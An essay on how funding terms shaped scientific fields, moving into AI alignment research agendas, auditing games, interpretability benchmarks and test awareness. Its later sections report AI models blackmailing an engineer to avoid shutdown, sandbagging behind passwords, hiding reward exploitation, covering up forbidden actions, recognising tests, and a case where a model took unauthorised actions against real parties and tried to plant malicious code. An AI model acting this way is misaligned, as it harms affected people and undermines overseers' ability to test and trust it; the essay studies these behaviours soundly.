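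In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how bacteria switch certain genes on and off. García Deister warns that historians who know how important this became may describe gene regulation as one of the fundamental problems the foundation had set out to solve, and then count the solution as a success for its plan. Robert Kohler, by contrast, thought Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines. If so, Weaver favoured certain tools without favouring particular answers.

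Weaver was cautious about claiming credit and called each grant "an experiment without a control", since nobody can know what would have happened without it. For the same reason, nobody can know whether a grant did harm. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* notes that historians have also debated whether the foundation concentrated power unfairly and failed to sustain promising lines of research, but a line of research that ended for lack of money in 1935 may have left them little evidence.

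### Computer time in exchange for data

In 1989 the US Department of Energy began funding a centre to compare climate models at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which already had the computers and a group of atmospheric scientists. *Celebrating Two Decades of the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison*, by Potter, Bader and colleagues, describes how the climate modeller Lawrence Gates had persuaded the department that someone should document how the models differed. Early comparisons had shown surprisingly large disagreements about basics such as present-day cloud cover and rainfall.

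Modellers of that period were often fiercely protective of their results, and sometimes compared two models by exchanging maps and diagrams. Someone looking at a map of January rainfall can see that it looks wrong over India, but can't tell much about why.

The centre offered groups computer time if they simulated the same ten years and handed over the output, which gave them a reason to be more open. According to Durack and colleagues, the earlier FANGIO comparison had required simple averages from a single endlessly repeated July, while AMIP required 120 consecutive months of three-dimensional output. Besides the longer runs, the groups got a good deal of free analysis, since 26 projects were set up to study the results.

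Potter and colleagues recall that many people did not see why anyone should pay for several climate models. Robert Cess and co-authors had given a good answer in 1990. Funding only the best-looking model would have saved money, but they could not then have been so confident that cloud feedback was a key problem, because differences between the models' results revealed it.

The department has not withdrawn its support, so nobody knows whether the comparisons would have survived without it. By the time of the IPCC's 2007 report, the centre had also become the archive for the whole field and had distributed model output to more than 1,200 scientists, who wrote over 300 papers. In 1990, joining a comparison got a modelling group more computing, but by CMIP's fifth phase it used up computing that some centres wanted for other research. They still joined, partly because governments now relied on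 the results.

### Paying rivals to model one task

The US Air Force wanted realistic simulated people for military training and planning. In return for Air Force funding, each AMBR team had to use BBN's simulator and explain its model to the expert panel. The funding paid for work that took one team more than two years, and the teams also got human data they might never have collected themselves.

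The sponsor had its own entry, DCOG, so it helped that an outside company ran the comparison. It also helped that the teams were not competing for a single contract. All four stayed for the later rounds, and a team whose model fitted badly could say so and fix it. Researchers would have had more reason to hide a weakness if admitting it had meant losing their salaries.

Some of the effort went to meeting the military's needs. The second round was mostly spent converting software to a military standard. This may have been useful to the Air Force, but psychologists learned little from it.

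When the project ended, no permanent centre took over the simulator and invited new entrants every few years. The organisers of the 2009 water tank challenge had to start again with a different task, and could offer the best entrants little more than a place at a conference. Climate modellers fared better because they had a permanent centre that kept the old results and could check whether newer models had improved.

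### Why pay for the option that looks worse?

These sponsors all supported several approaches at once. Funding only the approach with the best results so far might do more good with the same money, but it can also go wrong. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored how in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). Zollman's simulated researchers choose between two uncertain options, share results with some of their colleagues, and then use whichever option looks better.

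Suppose four research groups have an old method that works half the time. A new method works either 60% or 40% of the time, and each group thinks there is a 75% chance that the rate is 60%, so each group tries it ten times. The true rate is 60%, but the groups are unlucky and get 3, 4, 5 and 6 successes.

A success is 1.5 times as likely at the better rate as at the worse one (0.6/0.4), and a failure is 1.5 times as likely at the worse rate, so a group should multiply its odds by 1.5 for each success and divide them by 1.5 for each failure. If everyone sees all 40 results, with 18 successes and 22 failures, the odds fall from 3 to 3/1.5⁴, or about 0.59. Each group then thinks there is a 37% chance that the new method is better. They all return to the old method, and because nobody is trying the new one, no new evidence can correct the mistake.

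Now suppose the groups form a ring, and each sees only its own results and those of its two neighbours (groups 1 and 4 are neighbours):

| Group | Own successes (of 10) | Successes it sees (of 30) | Chance it gives the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 37% |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 21% |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 57% |

Groups 1 and 2 give up the new method, but groups 3 and 4 continue with it. If every group using the new method then gets the expected six successes in ten, group 1 returns to it after the next round and group 2 a round later. The groups do better here because they know less about one another's unlucky results.

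In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected researchers reached the right answer more often, but more slowly. Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients failed to find bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) later found that restricting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, the experiments are small and the options are nearly as good as each other. The ring example fits that description. If the new method works 60% of the time, the chance that 40 shared trials are bad enough to make everyone quit is about 4%. If each group ran 100 trials instead of ten, the chance would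 be less than one in 10,000, and the groups would have little reason to limit sharing. Frey and Šešelja (2020) changed several of the model's other assumptions and found that the effect of communication depended heavily on which assumptions they chose.

A funder can get this benefit without keeping researchers ignorant. Zollman also found that groups can stay varied if some members hold strong opinions and give up slowly, and a long grant can have much the same effect. Suppose all four groups see all the results, but group 4 has a grant that commits it to the new method for another round. If group 4 gets six successes in ten, everyone's odds rise from 0.59 to 1.33 and all four groups return to the new method, so one modest grant is enough to correct the error.

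### When the money followed the score

The defence agency DARPA tried two different ways of funding AI. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes the first. In the early 1960s the head of the agency's computing programme believed in funding people rather than projects. The agency gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and for about three decades it gave a handful of leading groups $2 million to $3 million a year with few conditions.

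This funding supported a wide variety of work but very little comparison of it. The groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon had different ideas of what intelligence was, and they drifted apart. Grantees kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another in front of the programme manager, who often lacked the expertise to judge their work. One history of the period describes managers judging projects by how nervous the speaker looked.

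In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed the contests that became the common task framework. Teams would write programs to transcribe speech, and the team whose program was most accurate on hidden recordings would win the grant. Every entrant had to share its methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat one based on hand-written rules. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won clearly. One speech researcher complained that the contests were like being back in first grade, but money was scarce and people took part. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly credits DARPA's authority and resources with making such contests normal in AI.

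Koch and Peterson argue that contests of this kind eventually narrowed the field. They interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. In the 1990s and 2000s, several kinds of machine learning did well, and each was popular for a time. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. From 2013, the number of papers on deep learning, which uses large neural networks, rose extremely fast, while work on the alternatives stagnated. If researchers need a record score to get a paper noticed, their safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current winner.

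The incentive probably explains only part of the narrowing. Research on the other methods mostly stayed level and shrank only as a share of a growing field. Machine learning had also held contests for about 25 years while keeping a variety of methods. Koch and Peterson themselves say that larger datasets, faster chips and spending by technology companies helped neural networks more than their rivals. Their history can't show how much each cause contributed, and some of the narrowing was surely a sensible response to a method that worked much better.

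A field can also narrow around a lead that isn't real. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that rankings often depend on which test set the organisers chose, and that random variation between runs can be larger than the reported gains. AlexNet's lead was too big to dismiss on these grounds. But its history supports continuing work on alternatives, because its design was nearly the same as a 1989 network's, and neural networks had been out of favour in the early 2000s. If everyone had followed the scores of that time, there might have been nobody ready to try the old design on faster chips.

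### When a leading scientist dies

A few powerful people can also narrow a field without any contest. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, comparing them with similar fields whose leaders were still alive.

After a leading scientist died, their former collaborators published much less in the field, while other researchers published about 8% more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the scientists were journal editors or members of grant committees when they died, so most had probably not been blocking rivals directly. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. But fewer newcomers entered fields where the leader's close collaborators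 held such positions.

This is better evidence of cause and effect than the histories provide, because the date of an early death has little to do with the state of the field. It shows that other scientists cited the newcomers, but not that the newcomers were right. The researchers also didn't compare different kinds of grant. Their result does suggest a risk in Weaver's method of choosing a field and then backing its leaders, since outsiders may avoid a field that already has a strong leader, even if nobody tells them to.

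### Which terms helped

The sponsors differed most in what they asked for and in whether a group had to beat its rivals to get paid:

| Sponsor | What it paid for | What groups had to do | Did payment depend on winning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation | Research, instruments and fellowships | Interest an officer in their project | No |
| Department of Energy | Computer time and a comparison centre | Run the same experiment and hand over the output | No |
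| Air Force | Four models of one task, and human data | Use one simulator and explain their models | No |
| DARPA, from 1987 | The most accurate program | Enter a contest and share their methods | Yes |

The Department of Energy and the Air Force did the most to help rivals compare their work without pushing them towards one approach. They paid groups to take part, gave them the same conditions and required them to share their results. A team could get an embarrassing result and still take part the next year. DARPA's contests made comparison even easier, but gave the losers a strong reason to copy the winner. Such copying was probably good for progress in speech recognition, since everyone agreed that a transcript should have the right words. It would be riskier in a field like AI alignment, where researchers disagree about what to score.

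These are only historical associations, since no sponsor assigned its terms at random and the fields differed in many other ways. Climate modellers already shared most of their physics, and the IPCC soon gave them another reason to cooperate. Builders of cognitive architectures had neither advantage, so the Department of Energy's terms might have achieved much less with them. Zollman's model shows how dropping an option too early could hurt a field, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

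A sponsor who pays everyone to take part, whatever their results, can also keep a weak programme going for decades, and can't tell from the comparison alone when to stop. All four architectures were still there when AMBR ended, and the number of climate models kept growing.

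## What alignment researchers disagree about

AI alignment has dozens of research agendas. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in an annual series, gives each a one-line aim and a list of its recent papers and posts. The survey counts a line of work as an agenda if the people in it share methods, aims or leaders, so an agenda can be one close-knit team or several hundred people who have never thought of themselves as a group.

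The survey is shallow, as its title indicates. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, and a researcher whose group appears in it complained that three of the entries had titles that looked made up. The counts are rough but give some idea of which areas people are working in.

### The main agendas

By far the largest group of researchers trains models towards good values. The survey estimates that this group has more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies. A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further to behave as they want. Some companies write down the values they are aiming for. *Claude's Constitution* describes the character Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to have, and warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. The agenda succeeds if a model behaves as its developers intended, even in situations nobody thought to train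 it on.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. As *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* explains, developers design only the training process and rarely understand the mechanisms a model learns from it. A researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model is about to refuse a request, then suppress the pattern and see whether the model stops refusing. Traditionally, an account of a mechanism succeeds if it correctly predicts the results of such interventions, but many researchers now prefer a more practical standard.

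Evaluators and auditors mostly test what a model does. They check whether it can carry out dangerous tasks, whether it deceives people, and whether it behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. The longest list in the survey, with 57 entries, covers attempts to provoke bad behaviour. An evaluation succeeds if it shows how the model will behave in real use. When a test finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether it has succeeded, because the model may be safe or the test may be too weak.

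Other researchers work on how people could oversee systems more capable than themselves. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) calls this scalable oversight, and it matters most when checking a system's work directly is impractical. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a small model supervises a larger one, much as people might one day have to supervise a system cleverer than they are. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that 2 to 20 people work on this full-time. Their work succeeds if the weaker supervisor gets reliable work out of the stronger system and can detect when its supervision is about to fail.

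Theorists look for definitions and proofs that would apply to any sufficiently capable agent, however it was built. Researchers in agent foundations try to define ideas like agency and optimisation precisely. Those pursuing the learning-theoretic agenda want a mathematical theory that covers both people and AIs and defines what it means for one to be aligned with the other. They would succeed by proving that a certain kind of training produces an aligned system, under assumptions that real systems meet, and a chatbot's good behaviour today has little bearing on whether they can.

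These agendas are not all rivals. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address why an AI might resist shutdown or correction. A theorist and an evaluator could both succeed. But researchers compete for money and people, and they often disagree about how hard alignment is, which affects whose work looks worth funding.

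### Sorting the disagreements

Like researchers in the older fields, alignment researchers disagree about facts, which methods are useful, and what counts as success. They also disagree about systems that nobody has built yet.

| Kind of disagreement | Example | What might change people's minds |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, with different predictions | Does training on ethical reasoning improve behaviour in very different situations? | Tests in situations the trainers did not choose |
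| About usefulness | Do simple interpretability tools catch more bad behaviour than elaborate ones? | Trying both on the same models |
| About standards | Should interpretability aim for full understanding or practical results? | Argument, since each side would score an experiment differently |
| About future systems | Will today's methods work on much more capable models? | Each new generation of models, but only in part |

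The last kind is especially hard to resolve, because people can agree about today's models and still expect very different things of later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calls most current models "pretty well aligned" and would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person, but remains very worried about future models. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

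An optimist could accept all of this and still expect the improvement to continue. Another good test result would do little to settle the dispute, because the pessimists already expect current models to do well on many tests. Climate modellers also have to wait decades to check their forecasts, but the physics they are modelling won't change in the meantime.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

One factual dispute that is easier to resolve is how far alignment training carries over to new situations. Developers need to know this because they can't train a model on every situation it will meet.

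In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved terribly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe trying to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. They first tried the obvious method of generating many similar dilemmas and training the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had behaved well. The rate of bad behaviour, averaged over three kinds of dilemma, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

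Kutasov and colleagues then tried training examples that looked much less like the test. In these, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated audit, where training directly on dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour.

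One account is that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. On this account, learning the reasons for good behaviour gives the model something to apply when no training example fits.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, was gloomier in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

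The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues' first method also generalised poorly, and they don't claim that their better methods solve the problem. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models, and they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. Lindsey gave a general judgement in an update about the team's plans, when Anthropic had much more capable models. Training on reasons might work well on Claude Sonnet 4 but less well on its successors.

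It is still unclear what the advice did. It may have given the model a better character, which would show up almost anywhere. It may instead have taught the model to handle anything that resembles an ethical dilemma, which would help much less on an ordinary job where nothing looks like one. Or the model may have become better at recognising stories written to test it.

An experiment could distinguish between these readings. Researchers would make three copies of one model and train the first on advice, the second on good behaviour in dilemmas and the third on the same amount of ordinary conversation. A separate team would write tests that the trainers had not seen. Some would be fictional dilemmas, and others long programming jobs in which the model comes across a password it has no permission to use. Each test would have a realistic version and an obviously staged one.

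If advice improves character, the first copy should outperform the others on every test. If advice only teaches the model to handle dilemmas, that copy's advantage should shrink or disappear on the programming jobs. If the model has learned to spot tests, the advantage should be large in the staged versions and small in the realistic ones. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment on larger models, because the dispute is partly about them.

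Supporters could explain away a failure by saying that the advice was not good enough. Kutasov and colleagues' results make that excuse plausible. When they left out a single step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution more closely, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Both sides would therefore have to approve the training data in advance.

Researchers would also have to agree on what the model learned before alignment training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) first trained models on documents discussing the values they were supposed to have. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values even after identical alignment training. So whether alignment training generalises may depend on the documents the model was trained on beforehand.

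### Full understanding or useful results?

The interpretability dispute is mainly about standards. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the field's goal to a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. He thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track.

That December, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from this goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, says the team now tries to solve specific safety problems and measures its progress by experiment. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) recommends working on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a safety goal. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering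 (adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour) worked better than more complex methods.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argued that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is actually happening, and that researchers were making plenty of progress toward simple, accurate descriptions of parts of networks.

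Suppose one method explains exactly how a small network adds two numbers, and another detects lies in a large model 95% of the time, though nobody knows why it works. A pragmatist will prefer the lie detector because it is useful now and its accuracy is easy to check. Someone on Gao's side may worry that it relies on a sign that happens to accompany lying in this model but might not in a later one. They can disagree in this way while accepting both results. A lie detection contest would favor the pragmatist, much as a prediction contest would have favored Breiman over Cox.

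The dispute is also partly factual, because full understanding is a more sensible goal if networks are easier to understand than most people assumed. Many researchers believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which makes the neurons hard to interpret. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in a 2026 essay. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), he examined neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B and found that about 90% seemed to have one main function, while only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures.

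Other laboratories can check this on other models. The larger hope is that such neurons could make whole networks understandable, which Africa describes as a working hypothesis. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in this idea, since its *Intentional design* presents interpretability as the key to a new way of training models. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not explain how the neurons work together.

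By December 2026 the pragmatic side had gained more support. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully, now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change is mostly due to urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss what is going wrong. Anthropic also needs to investigate its models' misbehaviour as it happens.

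These are good reasons to change priorities, but they don't show that full understanding is impossible or would be less valuable in the end. If the remaining ambitious teams lost their funding, the dispute would end unresolved, as happened with machine translation in the 1960s.

### Is the field pre-paradigmatic?

Some alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from Kuhn, who thought a young science consists of competing schools until one of them produces an achievement that the others accept as a model for their own work. These researchers usually conclude that alignment still lacks its basic concepts, and that people making small improvements to current methods may be improving the wrong thing.

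Alignment research agendas have different standards of success, and no result has persuaded theorists and model trainers to work on the same problems. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, calls it "enormously challenging" to measure the success of alignment research. Researchers have instead built benchmarks for particular failures, such as deception and flattery.

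Other researchers reply that most progress comes from small improvements, and that alignment doesn't need to wait for a breakthrough like Newton's. The hundreds of people who train models already share many methods and can tell whether a new one makes models less likely to blackmail people. They can make AI safer without agreeing on what an agent is, just as frequentists and Bayesians run useful clinical trials despite disagreeing about what a probability is.

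The word also suggests that a paradigm is coming, which isn't guaranteed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus in that neighbouring field to rapid technological change. Alignment may have the same problem, since the models its researchers study may be out of date within a year, whereas phage T4 hardly changed in half a century. If so, the field may not reach a consensus merely by getting older.

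It therefore seems fair to call the field as a whole "pre-paradigmatic," but this seems a poor argument against practical work, because researchers in some parts of the field, especially model training, already have enough in common to make steady progress. The label doesn't tell us whether that progress will be enough, since that depends on future systems.

People who think the field lacks a paradigm can still disagree about whether it has too many agendas. Some complain that a small field spreads its people too thinly, so few ideas get a serious trial. Defenders usually reply that nobody knows which agenda will work, so it makes sense to try several.

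The strength of that defence depends on how independent the agendas are. If five independent agendas each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five rely on one assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 20%. Much of the work on training, interpretability and evaluation studies current language models, so a very different kind of AI could make many of its results obsolete at once. Theory is a better hedge against that, but its assumptions may not fit any system people build.

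Effort is also divided very unevenly among the agendas. A field with more than 500 people on one agenda and at most 20 on another is relying mostly on the first, however many agendas a survey lists. Companies have a clear reason to pay for training that improves the models they sell, but much less reason to pay for a theorem about systems that don't exist yet. A funder who wants to hedge would do better to support small agendas that rest on different assumptions than to add another team to the largest one.

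## Shared tests and joint projects in alignment research

Alignment researchers have already tried methods similar to most of those that older fields used. They share models, set common tasks, check their rivals' work and write down what they agree on. Nearly all of these efforts are recent, so they have had much less time to work than the phage treaty or CMIP had.

### Hiding a fault in a model

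Nobody knows how an ordinary AI model would behave in every situation, so there is no answer key for it. Researchers can create one by training a model to have a particular fault, then asking other people to find it. They call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and bacteria that biologists study.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that rated its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know what it had learned then investigated it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective. The fourth could only chat with the model, while the others could also examine its internal activity and training data.

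Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the game harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, which an AI might do to hide a dangerous ability. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, and a "blue team" of similar size had 160 person-hours to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team. A referee enforced the rules.

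The blue team accused all three honest models of sandbagging and missed one of the two that were sandbagging, so it classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the blue team could not treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. This ambiguity may not matter to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do.

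This was close to an adversarial collaboration, and it was easier to judge than most because the organisers had set the correct answers themselves. But with only one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice game, Taylor and colleagues could not estimate how often such methods fail. A model that learned to sandbag without anyone intending it might be easier or harder to catch than these were.

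### Letting an AI play the auditor

People can't play the same game twice because they already know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two more to stop the model from confessing to it, which made 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

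| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a second AI writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that examined or changed the models' internal activity did worse than the best tools that used only their text. This result looks useful for choosing between interpretability and simpler testing, but it depended heavily on how the models had been trained. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone.

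The investigator may also be partly to blame. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code just to pass the tests. An interpretability tool flagged activity related to the format of such problems, but the investigator agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A supporter of the tool could fairly say that a better investigator would have followed the clue.

In some ways these models are better shared material than the phages were. Anyone can download an exact copy, and a laboratory can use one without accepting a rival's theory. But they may not resemble the models people are worried about. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that training a model to have a fault often damages it in other ways. Some of the models they examined had learned to answer only yes or no and could no longer explain a decision.

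Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. One interpretability tool tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. An earlier comparison may therefore have underrated that tool because the models were damaged. The T phages caused a similar problem. They kill their hosts, so researchers who studied only them learned nothing about phages that lie dormant.

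AuditBench's main models are versions of Llama 3.3, which Meta released in 2024. Auditors will need new shared test material whenever the models they care about change substantially.

### A test that changed a laboratory's plans

The sparse autoencoder was one of the most popular interpretability tools in 2024. It is a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept people would recognise, such as baseball, so that they can detect or strengthen that concept.

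*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticizes early studies for rarely comparing these autoencoders rigorously with simpler methods. Most used more convenient measures, such as how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce the original activity.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) set up a shared test with two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to include it in an answer. The test used two of Google's small Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each part of a model tested. Another AI gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer graded 2, 2 and 0 scored zero, although its ordinary average would be 1.33.

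Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering. For detection, one of the best methods was to compare the model's average activity with and without the concept. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similarly disappointing result. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in requests unlike those used in training, autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple formulas that recognise one property from a model's internal activity. The team then cut back its basic research on autoencoders. Tom Lieberum, a member of the team, was lead author of Gemma Scope, the collection of autoencoders that Wu and colleagues had tested. The shift to practical problems that Nanda described in December 2025 went further in the same direction.

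None of the AMBR teams gave up its architecture in this way. The DeepMind researchers had some advantages. Their experiments were fairly quick, and they had already agreed that the tool should help with a practical task. They could also move to other interpretability work without abandoning their expertise.

Other results were similar. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding autoencoders to a set of simple methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

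Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offered a partial rebuttal on Wu and colleagues' own benchmark. They used posts that people had tagged by topic to help label features, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Autoencoders then performed almost as well as a standard retraining method, but still worse than prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels, so their result shows that some features steer well, but not that a researcher could find one for any given concept.

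They also questioned whether prompting was a fair comparison, since developers train models to follow instructions. Whether it is fair depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a poem about baseball should just ask for one, but asking is a poor way to find out what a model is hiding. These scores also don't show whether full understanding is worth pursuing.

### What does a safety score measure?

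In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything besides general ability. They combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including a well-known test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could present a gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice they called "safetywashing".

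A benchmark of this kind can still measure something valuable, such as whether a model repeats fewer falsehoods, but it can't show that a safety method caused the improvement. If a model's general ability predicts a score of 80 and the model scores 82 after special training, the training may account for two points at most. Scores on some other benchmarks, including tests of bias, did not rise with capability in this way.

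Benchmarks have since multiplied. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 from 2018 onwards and classed only seven as widely adopted, though the criteria for wide adoption were loose, so the exact number means little. The catalogue also shows that a reader could easily compare scores that measure different things. A "safety score" in one benchmark concerns withholding forbidden information, while in another it is a weighted measure of medical safety.

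Alignment researchers have plenty of public tasks with scoring rules, but few that rival groups accept. One promising design, NESSiE, gives a model credit only if it withholds forbidden information and also provides permitted information in a matching case, so a model can't pass by refusing everything. Researchers who disagree about how cautious a model should be might accept such a test, at least where they agree on what to forbid.

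### Models that recognise a test

Alignment researchers increasingly share a problem with psychologists, whose volunteers may behave better when they know that someone is watching. Biologists who study phages and climate modelers don't have this problem. A phage multiplies in the same way whether or not anyone plans to count the plaques. A climate model solves the same equations when it is compared with rival models in a CMIP run as in any other run, although its builders may tune it to look good.

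On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published findings from testing models before their release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several properties that help people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

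A model may suspect a test without being sure of it, and may behave no differently. But a small difference in behaviour could make a test very misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 1.4%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real cases, the true rate in use will be 9.1%.

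Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affects a model's choices. An automated investigator examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audits, and a judge rated whether this awareness had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that this happened in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post reasonably criticizes Anthropic for not saying how the choices changed. A model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test causes a different problem from one that thinks nothing matters because nobody is real.

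An incident in July 2026 seems to have involved the second kind of reasoning. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5, which had access to the real internet, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one of them, it tried to slip malicious code into software that other people used.

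AISI and Anthropic investigated separately and published on the same day. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for AISI. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

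That seems right, and it means researchers now learn less than they used to when a model passes a test, though they still learn something when one fails.

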